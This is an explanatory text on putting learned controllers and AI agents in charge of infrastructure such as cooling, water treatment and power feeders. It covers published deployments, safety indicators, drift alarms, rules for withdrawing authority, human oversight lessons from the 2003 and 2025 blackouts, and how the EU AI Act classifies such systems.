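Time without an incident is a weak reason to move to the next step, because a month without failures is statistically compatible with an average of three failures a month. Better reasons are that the measured voltages match the predictions, engineers can explain every refusal by the gate, the fallback has worked each time they deliberately triggered it, and each owner has received the correct share. Before the trial starts, the company should write down these conditions and the results that would lead it to withdraw the agent's authority. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised the savings will have to decide during the trial whether a reading of 1.051 pu matters.

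## Learning controllers in real plants, and monitoring after release

A few learned controllers have gone through stages like these and now adjust real equipment. Most control slow processes, such as cooling a building or dosing a chemical. Most of the public evidence about them comes from the companies that built or use them.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google and the AI company DeepMind first built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, who decided whether to use them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. But the staff found the recommendations too much work to carry out, so in 2018 Google gave the software direct control at several sites.

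*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts how much energy each possible action would use. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently and actions that would break the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the software breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and staff can return to the older rules at any time.

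Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Google limited the software to a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings. Gamble and Gao, who worked on the project, do not report how many failovers or staff interventions occurred.

A later trial measured savings more carefully. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues let a learned controller run the chillers on a university campus and in a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. It chose 12 settings every five minutes, subject to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The building's own control system could alter an unsafe action or switch back to its ordinary rules.

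For three months at each site, the learned controller and the ordinary rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, the supplier of the building controls, so this was not an independent test. But alternating the days makes it much less likely that good weather produced the result.

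They also reported that the controller kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did. An occasional breach may be acceptable if it makes a shop slightly too warm, but the same record would not support a claim that a controller keeps voltage below a ceiling.

### A distillation column in Japan

At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, the same interval as the feeder agent's. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, and its supplier Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator to take over the job.

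Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators first spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand. The controller then operated the valves directly, within fixed limits. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold. Operators could also stop the controller and return to conventional control.

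The controller ran continuously for 840 hours from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Yokogawa (2022) reported that people had only needed to monitor it. That is a short record, because 840 hours without a takeover are statistically compatible with about 31 takeovers a year. The owner officially adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) claimed that it ran stably through temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control.

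In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Taken at face value, this suggests that such problems occur less than about once a year. That estimate depends on what ENEOS counts as model-related, and Yokogawa sponsored the article that reports Sakura's statement.

Yokogawa has since deployed several agents at once. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) describes how they directly control a unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In the initial results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The detailed evaluation was still under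 way.

### Drinking water and wastewater

An early trial at a wastewater plant in Lleida, Spain, used a constrained Markov decision process, the framework described earlier for the feeder. *IBM Cognitive Technology Helps Aqualia to Reduce Costs and Save Resources* reports that the one-year pilot cut electricity use by 13.5% and sludge by 17%, and removed more nitrogen.

Drinking water calls for more caution. In the town of Drayton Valley in Alberta, Canada, researchers first tried a learning agent on a small pilot plant and sent all the treated water to the sewer, according to *ISL Adapt* by Amii, a machine-learning institute in the province. The company RL Core later put an agent in the town's treatment plant to set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them.

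In Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), an RL Core engineer says that operators set hard limits before an agent goes live and always remain in control. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* claims 13% lower chemical costs, compared with operators' dosing in 2025, and a response time of one hour instead of 12. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* also gives 13%, probably from the same measurement. A safety case would need other figures, such as the hourly clarity of the treated water and how often operators overrode the dose.

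In 2026, RL Core launched a general product for water companies that keeps adapting after installation, while operators retain manual control. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, chief executive Ganesh Rao gives a good reason for keeping manual control, which is that operators can anticipate events the agent can't, such as a football game that is about to raise demand. For a new customer with a large electricity bill for aeration, the company had only a simulated estimate of savings, at 15–20%.

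Simulated savings are common in this field. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of one type of treatment plant, distinguishes measured savings from projected ones. The savings measured at full-scale plants came from conventional control, while the others were projected in simulations or pilots. A paper's title can make it unclear which kind it reports. In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) modelled a full-scale digester, but their controller learned from 2.7 years of simulated operation.

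### Electricity and rail

In electricity control rooms, most comparable software only advises. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, suggests changes to connections inside substations. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple changes of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. But GridOptions covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything except planning the next day.

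Britain's system operator, NESO, found in a review that 13 grid operators had similar tools partly developed and in operation, but it judged the technology to be at an early stage. Staff at both operators in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) still chose the connections from experience.

Language models are also used in control rooms to advise operators. An assistant from EPRI (2026), a US research institute, answers plain-English questions about alarms. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs several grid-analysis tools and briefs the operator on the results.

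Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, has gone further by letting its AI tool act without approval, while operators check regularly. The tool decides how much control energy (the reserve power that keeps supply and demand equal) the grid needs and activates the cheapest offers from suppliers. Its choices are therefore much narrower than those of a tool that can switch any line.

The equivalent task on a railway is traffic management, which includes deciding which train goes first when a delay brings two to the same stretch of track. Much of the published work on learned dispatchers uses simulators such as Flatland, which Swiss Federal Railways helped create. A conventional planning program rather than a learned agent won Flatland's 2020 competition. On a real line, a dispatching agent would still have to work through the signalling interlocking, which blocks conflicting routes and so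 acts as a gate.

### What these records support

A learned controller can evidently run a slow process for months or sometimes years within limits that engineers set, with older controls ready to take over. This is useful evidence for the feeder, whose agent would also work slowly and within limits.

The evidence on rare failures is much weaker. Companies usually publish their energy or chemical savings but seldom publish near misses, overrides or refused actions, which a safety case needs more. They also have little reason to announce abandoned trials, so the published cases probably look better than the full set. None of these controllers had to divide a benefit or a burden among households. The network company therefore has to collect most of its own evidence after release.

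### Safety performance indicators

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* finds no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are developing indicators for whole sectors. These cover problems that an operator watching a single line could miss, such as dependence on a few suppliers and loss of staff skills.

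For one system, engineers use safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement tied to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when it may no longer hold. Total energy exported is not one, because it could rise while the line became less safe. These would suit the feeder, with illustrative thresholds:

| Indicator | What it tests | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
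| Voltage at the far house | No house rises above 1.05 pu | Any reading above 1.048 pu |
| Export above an owner's limit | Every inverter obeys its limit | More than 0.5 kW for five minutes |
| Unsafe limits proposed by the agent | At most one in 3,000 hours | Two in 30 days |
| Shortfalls, counted separately for each owner | The agent shares the export correctly | More than 1% of a month's intervals |
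| Result of each fallback test | The line returns to a safe state | Any failure |

The first threshold is below the legal limit so that the company gets a warning before a breach. The third catches near misses that the gate blocks before they reach a customer. If the agent proposes unsafe limits once in 3,000 hours on average, the chance of two or more in 30 days is about 2.5%, so one feeder would cross the threshold by chance about once every three years.

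Across 1,000 feeders, however, about 25 would cross the single-feeder threshold by chance every month, so the company also needs a threshold for the whole fleet. At the claimed rate, 1,000 agents should make about 240 unsafe proposals a month. A sudden rise to 400 would suggest a shared fault, even if few individual feeders stood out.

### Detecting drift

Drift is harder to spot than a breach because each day's error can look harmless. On the feeder, the company can track a daily error, $e_t$, which is the gap between the measured and predicted voltage at the far house, averaged over the two hours around midday. Suppose that in the year before release, $e_t$ averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.0005 pu, about a tenth of a volt.

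A simple alarm might sound when one day's error exceeds 0.0015 pu, three standard deviations. If the true voltage has drifted up by 0.0005 pu, that alarm takes 44 days on average to sound. A cumulative sum is faster because it adds up small errors in the same direction:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-0.00025),\qquad S_0=0.$$

The company investigates when $S_t$ reaches 0.0025 pu. The subtraction keeps ordinary errors from building up. With a steady drift of 0.0005 pu, the sum grows by 0.00025 pu a day and reaches the threshold on the tenth day, while the drift takes up only a tenth of the gate's 0.005 pu margin. If the far household sold its electric car, the error would grow by about 0.004 pu and the sum would pass the threshold on the first day.

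If the errors are normally distributed and independent from day to day, a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years. Real errors are less independent, since a fortnight of clear skies can push them all in the same direction. The company should therefore first run the test on its old data and count the alarms. A second sum with the signs reversed would catch predictions that are too high, which make the owners export less than they could.

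This test relies on the meter being accurate. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors in the cooling plant drifted, and they checked the sensors against each other. When only one chiller was running, the water leaving it should have been the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe. The feeder's meters can be checked in a similar way, because they should all read nearly the same voltage when almost no power is flowing. The cooling plant's readings also jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. A controller that has learned to compensate for a faulty sensor can therefore go wrong when an engineer repairs the sensor, so maintenance should trigger a check too.

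### Logs and incident reviews

To explain an alarm, engineers must be able to reconstruct the decision behind it. For every interval, the log should record the readings and forecast, the versions of the agent and the network map, the proposed limits, the gate's response, the command sent, each inverter's response and the resulting voltage. For a language-model agent, it should also include the text the model received and every tool call. The agent must not be able to change the log. One feeder produces about 35,000 entries a year, which take up little storage.

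Reviews should cover near misses as well as breaches. If the far house reaches 1.049 pu, nobody is harmed, but the reviewers still have to find out whether the network map was wrong, an inverter exceeded its limit or the gate used an old reading. They then check whether other feeders have the same problem. Each review should end with a change to the system, the safety case or both, or with a written reason for changing neither.

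### Withdrawing authority

The company should write the withdrawal rule in advance, as it did for the trial. On the feeder, it could have three levels:

- A reading above 1.05 pu, or an inverter that ignores its limit, immediately triggers the fixed cap of 8 kW. If one inverter ignores the cap as well, it has to disconnect.
- A drift alarm lowers the gate's ceiling from 1.045 to 1.04 pu and brings back approval by an engineer until someone finds the cause.
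- Two unsafe proposals in 30 days send the agent back to shadow mode, even if the gate stopped both.

At the second level, the lower ceiling means the agent can guarantee 15 kW each only while the substation voltage is at or below 1.022 pu, so the owners will spend more time under the fixed cap.

Any engineer on duty should be able to withdraw the controller's authority without permission, but restoring it should require a known cause, a tested repair and approval from someone whose budget does not depend on the controller's savings.

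A company may also be tempted to loosen a threshold that keeps setting off alarms, and sometimes this is right. In the cooling trial, a few limits were so tight that both the learned controller and the ordinary rule-based one broke them, and the researchers worked with Trane to correct them. But only the regulator can change a limit that comes from a licence.

### When an assumption fails

A dynamic safety case links these measurements to the claims in its argument. When an indicator crosses its threshold or a stated condition stops being true, the company marks the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it. Each stays marked this way until someone supplies new evidence, narrows the claim or changes the system.

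If a fourth owner installs panels next to the middle house, the safety case's main claim no longer applies, because the case covers only three solar owners. Guaranteeing 15 kW to each of the four raises the voltage at the far house by 0.024 pu instead of 0.018, and the highest substation voltage at which the company can meet its guarantee falls from 1.027 to 1.021 pu.

The fallback also fails. Four owners exporting 8 kW each raise the voltage at the far house by 0.0128 pu, so with the substation at 1.04 pu, it would reach 1.0528 pu. The company has to lower the stored cap before it connects the new panels. The claim about low voltage in winter still holds, because it already assumes that nobody exports. Without links between the claims and their conditions, an engineer might retrain the agent for four owners and forget to check the cap.

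Software can reopen a claim automatically only if someone thought to write down and measure the assumption behind it. The company should therefore also review the whole argument from time to time, with people who did not write it.

### Approving a retrained model

ENEOS Materials kept the same model in use after modifying its plant, which avoids having to approve a new model but requires a check that the old one still suits the plant. Luo and colleagues instead retrained their controller every day. Their three-month trial used the controller on alternate days, so up to 45 versions could each have run the plant for a day. The measured saving was therefore evidence about the training procedure more than about any single version.

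Their experience also shows why prediction accuracy is not enough to approve an update. The ordinary rules had nearly always used the same settings, so a model could predict energy use well from the other readings without using the settings at all, and it would then be useless for choosing them. Luo and colleagues therefore tested models by changing one input, such as shifting a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected.

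The feeder agent could face similar tests. If the line is full and the substation voltage rises by 0.001 pu, the new limits must offset that rise at the far house, for instance by cutting the near owner's limit by 5 kW or the far owner's by 1.7 kW. A failed test should block the update automatically.

How much approval a change needs depends on which claims rest on the part that changed:

| Change | Suitable approval |
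|---|---|
| Retraining on new data, with the same inputs, reward and method | Automatic tests and a short period in shadow mode, under a procedure approved in advance |
| A new reward, a new input or a new version of a supplier's language model | Review by engineers, the full set of tests, and a return to approval of each action |
| A change to the gate, network twin, fallback or permitted range | Fresh approval of the safety case before use |

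The first row is reasonable for the feeder only because the voltage claim relies on the gate. If the agent were the only safeguard, every retrained version would need the same evidence as the first. Even with the gate, an update can weaken the argument, because the company measured the gate's miss rate on one set of unsafe proposals and a retrained agent might make a different kind that the gate misses more often. The tests should therefore include the new agent's own proposals.

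Retraining is also the wrong response to some alarms. If a meter has started to read too low, an agent trained on its data will learn to allow too much export. The measured and predicted voltages may then agree again while the real voltage is too high. The company should find the cause of the drift before it retrains the agent. It should put the new version on a few feeders first and keep the old version ready to restore.

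## Human operators and the return to manual control

Withdrawing an agent's authority helps only if someone or something else can do its job. On the feeder, the stored cap of 8 kW can replace the agent for a while, but an engineer then has to find the fault, set new limits by hand and decide when the agent can resume control. Many safety cases also rely on people earlier, to notice a bad action and stop it. The company needs evidence that people can do both, because they react more slowly than most electrical faults develop, and their skills fade without practice.

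### What a person adds at each degree of authority

If the agent only advises, the safety case can rely on the engineer's judgement, provided the engineer could still set the limits without the agent. If the agent needs the engineer's approval or gives the engineer time to veto its actions, the safety case relies on the engineer to catch bad proposals. If the agent acts alone, the safety case can rely only on what people do afterwards, such as spotting a trend or taking over.

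The better the agent is, the harder it is to catch its mistakes. Suppose, as before, that it proposes unsafe limits once in 3,000 hours. At four proposals an hour, an engineer would see one unsafe proposal in 12,000, or about one every four months. If the engineer catches 60% of the unsafe proposals, one gets through every 7,500 hours, compared with one every 100,000 hours for a gate that misses 3%. Using both would be safer than using the gate alone, unless the engineer's screen shows the same wrong voltages the gate relied on.

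### Time available and time needed

A person has to notice a problem, understand it and act. On the feeder, an engineer might take two minutes to notice an alarm, five to work out whether the meter or the network twin is wrong, and one to send the cap. A veto period of five minutes would therefore be no protection. The times available vary enormously, as these typical figures show:

| Event | Time available | What a person can do |
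|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | About a tenth of a second | Nothing, so an automatic relay has to open the breaker |
| Loss of a large power station | Seconds before the grid's frequency falls too far | Rebuild the reserves after automatic controls have stopped the fall |
| Overloaded power line | Minutes, while the metal heats up | Reroute or reduce the power, if a plan is ready |
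| Falling reservoir | Hours | Find the cause, phone colleagues and send a crew |

British nuclear designers have long assumed that operators will take no necessary safety action in the first 30 minutes after a fault. By that standard, a safety case could rely on a person to protect a reservoir, but not to correct the voltage on a feeder, which has to happen sooner.

CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It suggests requiring a person to intervene at points triggered by a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor. For example, whenever the agent proposes changing an owner's limit by more than 20 kW, the feeder's gate could call an engineer and keep the old limits where they are still safe.

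### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. No AI agent caused the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarizes the official investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including weak voltage control and generator disconnections. High voltage made generators disconnect, and because those generators had been absorbing reactive power, each disconnection raised the voltage further.

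The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate in two episodes. Operators damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points. |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada. |
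| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |

The separation from France came only 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. An engineer who needed eight minutes and started as soon as the voltage began to rise would have finished more than six minutes too late.

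Shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, could have helped, but operators had to switch them on by hand. Spanish operators had connected about 58% of their reactor capacity by 12:32 and could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down. The panel recommends automatic control of these reactors.

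Automation alone was not enough either. The automatic defence plans in both countries worked as intended, but they were designed mainly for falling frequency. They disconnected customers, which could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

People could have made a difference in the two hours before the Spanish grid collapsed, but the last 24 seconds were too short for them to help. Slower remedies needed a decision long before the collapse. In the last half hour, the grid operator asked for more thermal power stations to help control the voltage. The quickest one offered needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). To be ready by 12:33, it would have had to start at about 11:03, an hour before the first oscillation. ENTSO-E's panel dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, so there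 was some early warning, though its importance is much easier to see afterwards.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had much more time but no working alarms. According to the 2004 final report of the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated that day's blackout, the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working without warning shortly after 14:14. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The fault was in conventional software, and no AI agent was involved.

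Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but the calls didn't match what FirstEnergy's operators saw on their screens. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not promptly tell the control room that it had lost its alarms. At about 16:06, another major line disconnected and the failure spread beyond the operators' control. Around 50 million people lost power. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout.

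The operators had an hour to respond after the first of those lines failed, so lack of time was less of a problem than their information about the grid, which was an hour or more out of date. If an agent had asked them to approve its actions that afternoon, they would have judged its proposals using that outdated information.

Silent alarms should therefore never count as evidence of safety. On the feeder, the alarm system can send a signal every minute, and a separate device can sound if the signal stops. The engineer's screen should also show the age of each reading and the value from the independent meter at the far house. The company can test these measures by switching off the alarms during an exercise and timing how long staff take to notice.

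### Ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people often make poor backups for machines. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask people to watch for rare failures, although even a motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour when little happens on the screen. People who monitor a task instead of doing it also lose practice at it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

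An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the water tower's customers use 120 m³ an hour and its pump can deliver 150. A leak starts and grows by 5 m³ an hour each day. The controller pumps more, so the level stays normal for six days. On the seventh day, the leak reaches 35 m³ an hour, which exceeds the pump's spare capacity, so the level starts to fall. An operator who saw the pumping rate as well as the level could have noticed the leak several days earlier.

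Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an agent has no chance to do this.

### Automation bias

People also tend to follow a computer's advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that contradicted reliable instruments, the students followed it about 65% of the time.

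The participants were students in a laboratory, so the percentages do not predict how a trained control-room engineer would behave. In a 2012 review of mainly medical studies, Kate Goddard and colleagues found a smaller effect. Wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

A company can measure how well its engineers catch unsafe proposals by occasionally planting one, with the gate ready to block it if the engineer approves it. Airport security software tests staff in a similar way by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens. To claim with 95% confidence that its engineers catch at least 90% of unsafe proposals, the company needs them to catch 29 planted ones in a row. The planted proposals also keep engineers more alert than real ones would, so the company must keep planting them for as long as it relies on the result.

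Automation can also move work from one person to another. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) examines trains that drive themselves while a driver supervises. Its analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden predicted boredom, fatigue and fading skills, but did not measure these effects over years of service. In a Dutch simulation with people in all the roles, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automated trains did not fit the existing traffic system and procedures. A safety case that covered only the drivers would have missed this extra work in the control centre.

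### The AI4REALNET project

AI4REALNET is a European research project on how people and AI can jointly run power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*. The project studies three arrangements, listed in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. By September 2025, it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with methods for assessing operators' workload and trust. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two campaigns that use simulated environments.

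*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions, TenneT's advisory tool, with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked only about the last tasks, and two needed more help. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three of the operators then worked freely on larger tasks and rated the workload at zero and the usability at 92. The researchers had picked two of these three because they had done especially well in the first round.

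These are good results for a tool that people use calmly to plan ahead. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not include poor advice from the tool, so it cannot show whether operators would have rejected such advice. GridOptions shows evidence for and against several options, which should discourage blind acceptance, but this effect is also untested. Operators sometimes skipped the final step, opening the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches to move. This is reasonable for an experienced operator, but a newcomer who had learned the job with the tool might skip the drawing without knowing which switches to move.

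The project is also developing software that predicts when an agent is about to fail. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi et al., 2025) similarly describes an assistant that alerts the operator early when its confidence is low. Such warnings are useful only if they leave a person enough time to respond and most of them are correct. Suppose a predictor for the feeder agent checks every proposal and wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time. Over 3,000 hours, it would produce about 120 false alarms for one unsafe proposal. Across a thousand feeders, it would produce about 960 false alarms a day, and engineers would soon stop reading them.

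In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess agents on the regulator-certified simulator course that trainee controllers take, with human instructors involved in the assessment. This gives agents and people a common standard. It would be just as useful to test whether a controller who has supervised an agent for a year can still pass the course without the agent's help.

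### What manual control requires

A plan to revert to manual control depends on having enough people available. If a shared fault sends 1,000 feeders to their fixed caps, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to check and restore each one, ten engineers will need more than 33 hours. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which feeders to restore first.

The engineers also need practice that normal operation no longer gives them. If the company withdraws the agent once every three years and six engineers share the shifts, each will handle a real withdrawal about once every 18 years. The company could have each engineer set the limits by hand for one day a month and check the results against both the voltage ceiling and the sharing rule. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output by other means, such as separate voltage readings or their own senses.

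Local controls matter because the fault that disables the agent may also cut the link to the control room. Someone must be able to drive to the substation, read the voltage and switch equipment by hand, with tools and passwords that don't depend on the failed network. CISA says the operator, not just the supplier, should be able to disable AI features, and that emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

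The Iberian blackout showed that procedures companies already have can fail. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from their own power stations failed, according to Power Magazine. Some of the generating units meant for this were hard to start, and voice links failed at distribution companies and generators. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4:00 the next morning. The panel wants realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

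A written procedure for the feeder should state who takes over and what they need to know, including the limits in force, the latest independent readings and the data that may be wrong. The company should then test the procedure on a sunny afternoon, warning only the supervisor in advance. It should record how long the engineer took, whether the voltage at any house came close to 1.05 pu, and how much export each owner lost.

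### When to require approval

The case for mandatory human approval is strongest when an action is rare, serious and hard to reverse. A person may know something no sensor records, for example that a crew is working on a line. Approval also leaves a named person responsible, and making real decisions keeps operators in practice.

Critics reply that approval is often only nominal oversight. A person who approves thousands of good proposals, with little time and the same data as the agent, will probably approve the bad one too. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Waiting for approval can also do harm, as it would with the Spanish reactors.

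Each side is right about some tasks. A person should approve a decision to cut power to a district during a wildfire, return a suspended agent to service or raise the gate's voltage ceiling. These decisions allow minutes or hours for thought, and some involve choosing who bears a loss. Human approval makes little sense for export limits that change every 15 minutes on a thousand feeders, or for anything that must happen within seconds. In those cases, the company should rely on the gate and automatic protection, and have people review the results.

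An operator may have only ten minutes to approve an agent's response to an overloaded power line. One solution is to approve plans in advance. In the morning, engineers can check a list of switching actions that the agent may use that afternoon, with the conditions for each. The agent then needs fresh approval only for actions that are not on the list.

A company that requires engineers to approve an agent's actions should record how long each approval takes and how many deliberately planted errors the engineers reject. If the typical approval takes four seconds and the engineers miss half the planted errors, the safety case should not count approval as a safeguard.

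## Laws and official guidance written for AI

A company may have a legal duty to keep people in charge of its agent even if it no longer counts human approval as a safeguard. The main law that could impose this duty is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. Security agencies, standards bodies and a few American states have also written about AI in infrastructure, but much of their work is advice, which a company may depart from if it has a good reason.

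### When an infrastructure agent is high-risk

The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A learned controller and a language-model agent fit this definition. The fixed-rule program that allocates export limits one customer at a time probably doesn't, because engineers wrote every step.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways are not listed, but AI in trains or signalling can still become high-risk through EU laws on regulated products. Most of the detailed requirements then have to come from railway law.

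The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for the infrastructure uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

Under the first condition, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so prevent injury or damage to property. The draft lists six ways to do this: detecting danger, detecting the need for essential maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, and supervising another safety system. Software used only to inform people, organise work, improve efficiency or provide cybersecurity does not qualify.

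The second condition is that a national government has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same chlorine agent could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a smaller one. A company may have to keep its status confidential, but the European Commission notes that the company can require a supplier to meet the high-risk rules without saying why.

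The draft includes these examples:

| Sector | Safety component | Not a safety component |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | AI that predicts the load on a network |
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights; AI that detects heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic analysis that does not itself change the signals |
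| Water | An AI pressure sensor; AI that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water | None given |
| Gas | None given | AI that predicts pipeline maintenance, while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; warnings of likely outages; 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalance |

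Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. AI that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions. A tool that warns the control room of an outage is not high-risk, although its warning also supports such a decision. The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but it doesn't treat the forecasting tool as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. It does treat a tool that translates between drivers and a control centre as high-risk. An operator with a borderline system would need legal advice as well as the table.

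### Running a network or protecting it

None of the electricity examples is an agent that sends set points to equipment by itself. The closest comparison is the AI that adjusts traffic lights, which counts as a safety component even though its routine function is running the network. However, the draft excludes grid optimisation from that category when other equipment handles the core safety functions.

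The binding text has changed since the draft came out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. A component now counts as a safety component in either of two cases:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

The amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the second test overrides this exclusion. An agent whose only stated goal is to save energy is therefore still a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

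Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the draft's part on regulated products. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

It is harder to decide whether the feeder agent is a safety component. If it failed and let all three owners export 50 kW while the substation was at 1.02 pu, the voltage at the far house would reach 1.08 pu, or 248.4 volts on a 230-volt line. That exceeds the licence's ceiling of 1.05 pu but stays within the 10% band of the European voltage standard, so the company could argue that nobody is in danger. It could also argue that the run-time gate would have refused the agent's limits, which is relevant because the European Commission says an assessment should consider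 whether a backup could prevent the harm. The feeder agent with its gate is probably not a safety component.

The gate is clearly protective. But if it only solves power-flow equations and compares the result with a ceiling, it is probably not an AI system, and the whole arrangement would then fall outside the high-risk rules. If the company replaced the equations with a trained neural network, the gate would be an AI system with a safety purpose and would probably be high-risk.

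Counting a backup is sensible because it rewards companies for installing one. But the draft includes no test of whether the backup is independent. A company could have cited the ordinary gate in Xia's simulation as its backup, even though false data made it fail almost every time.

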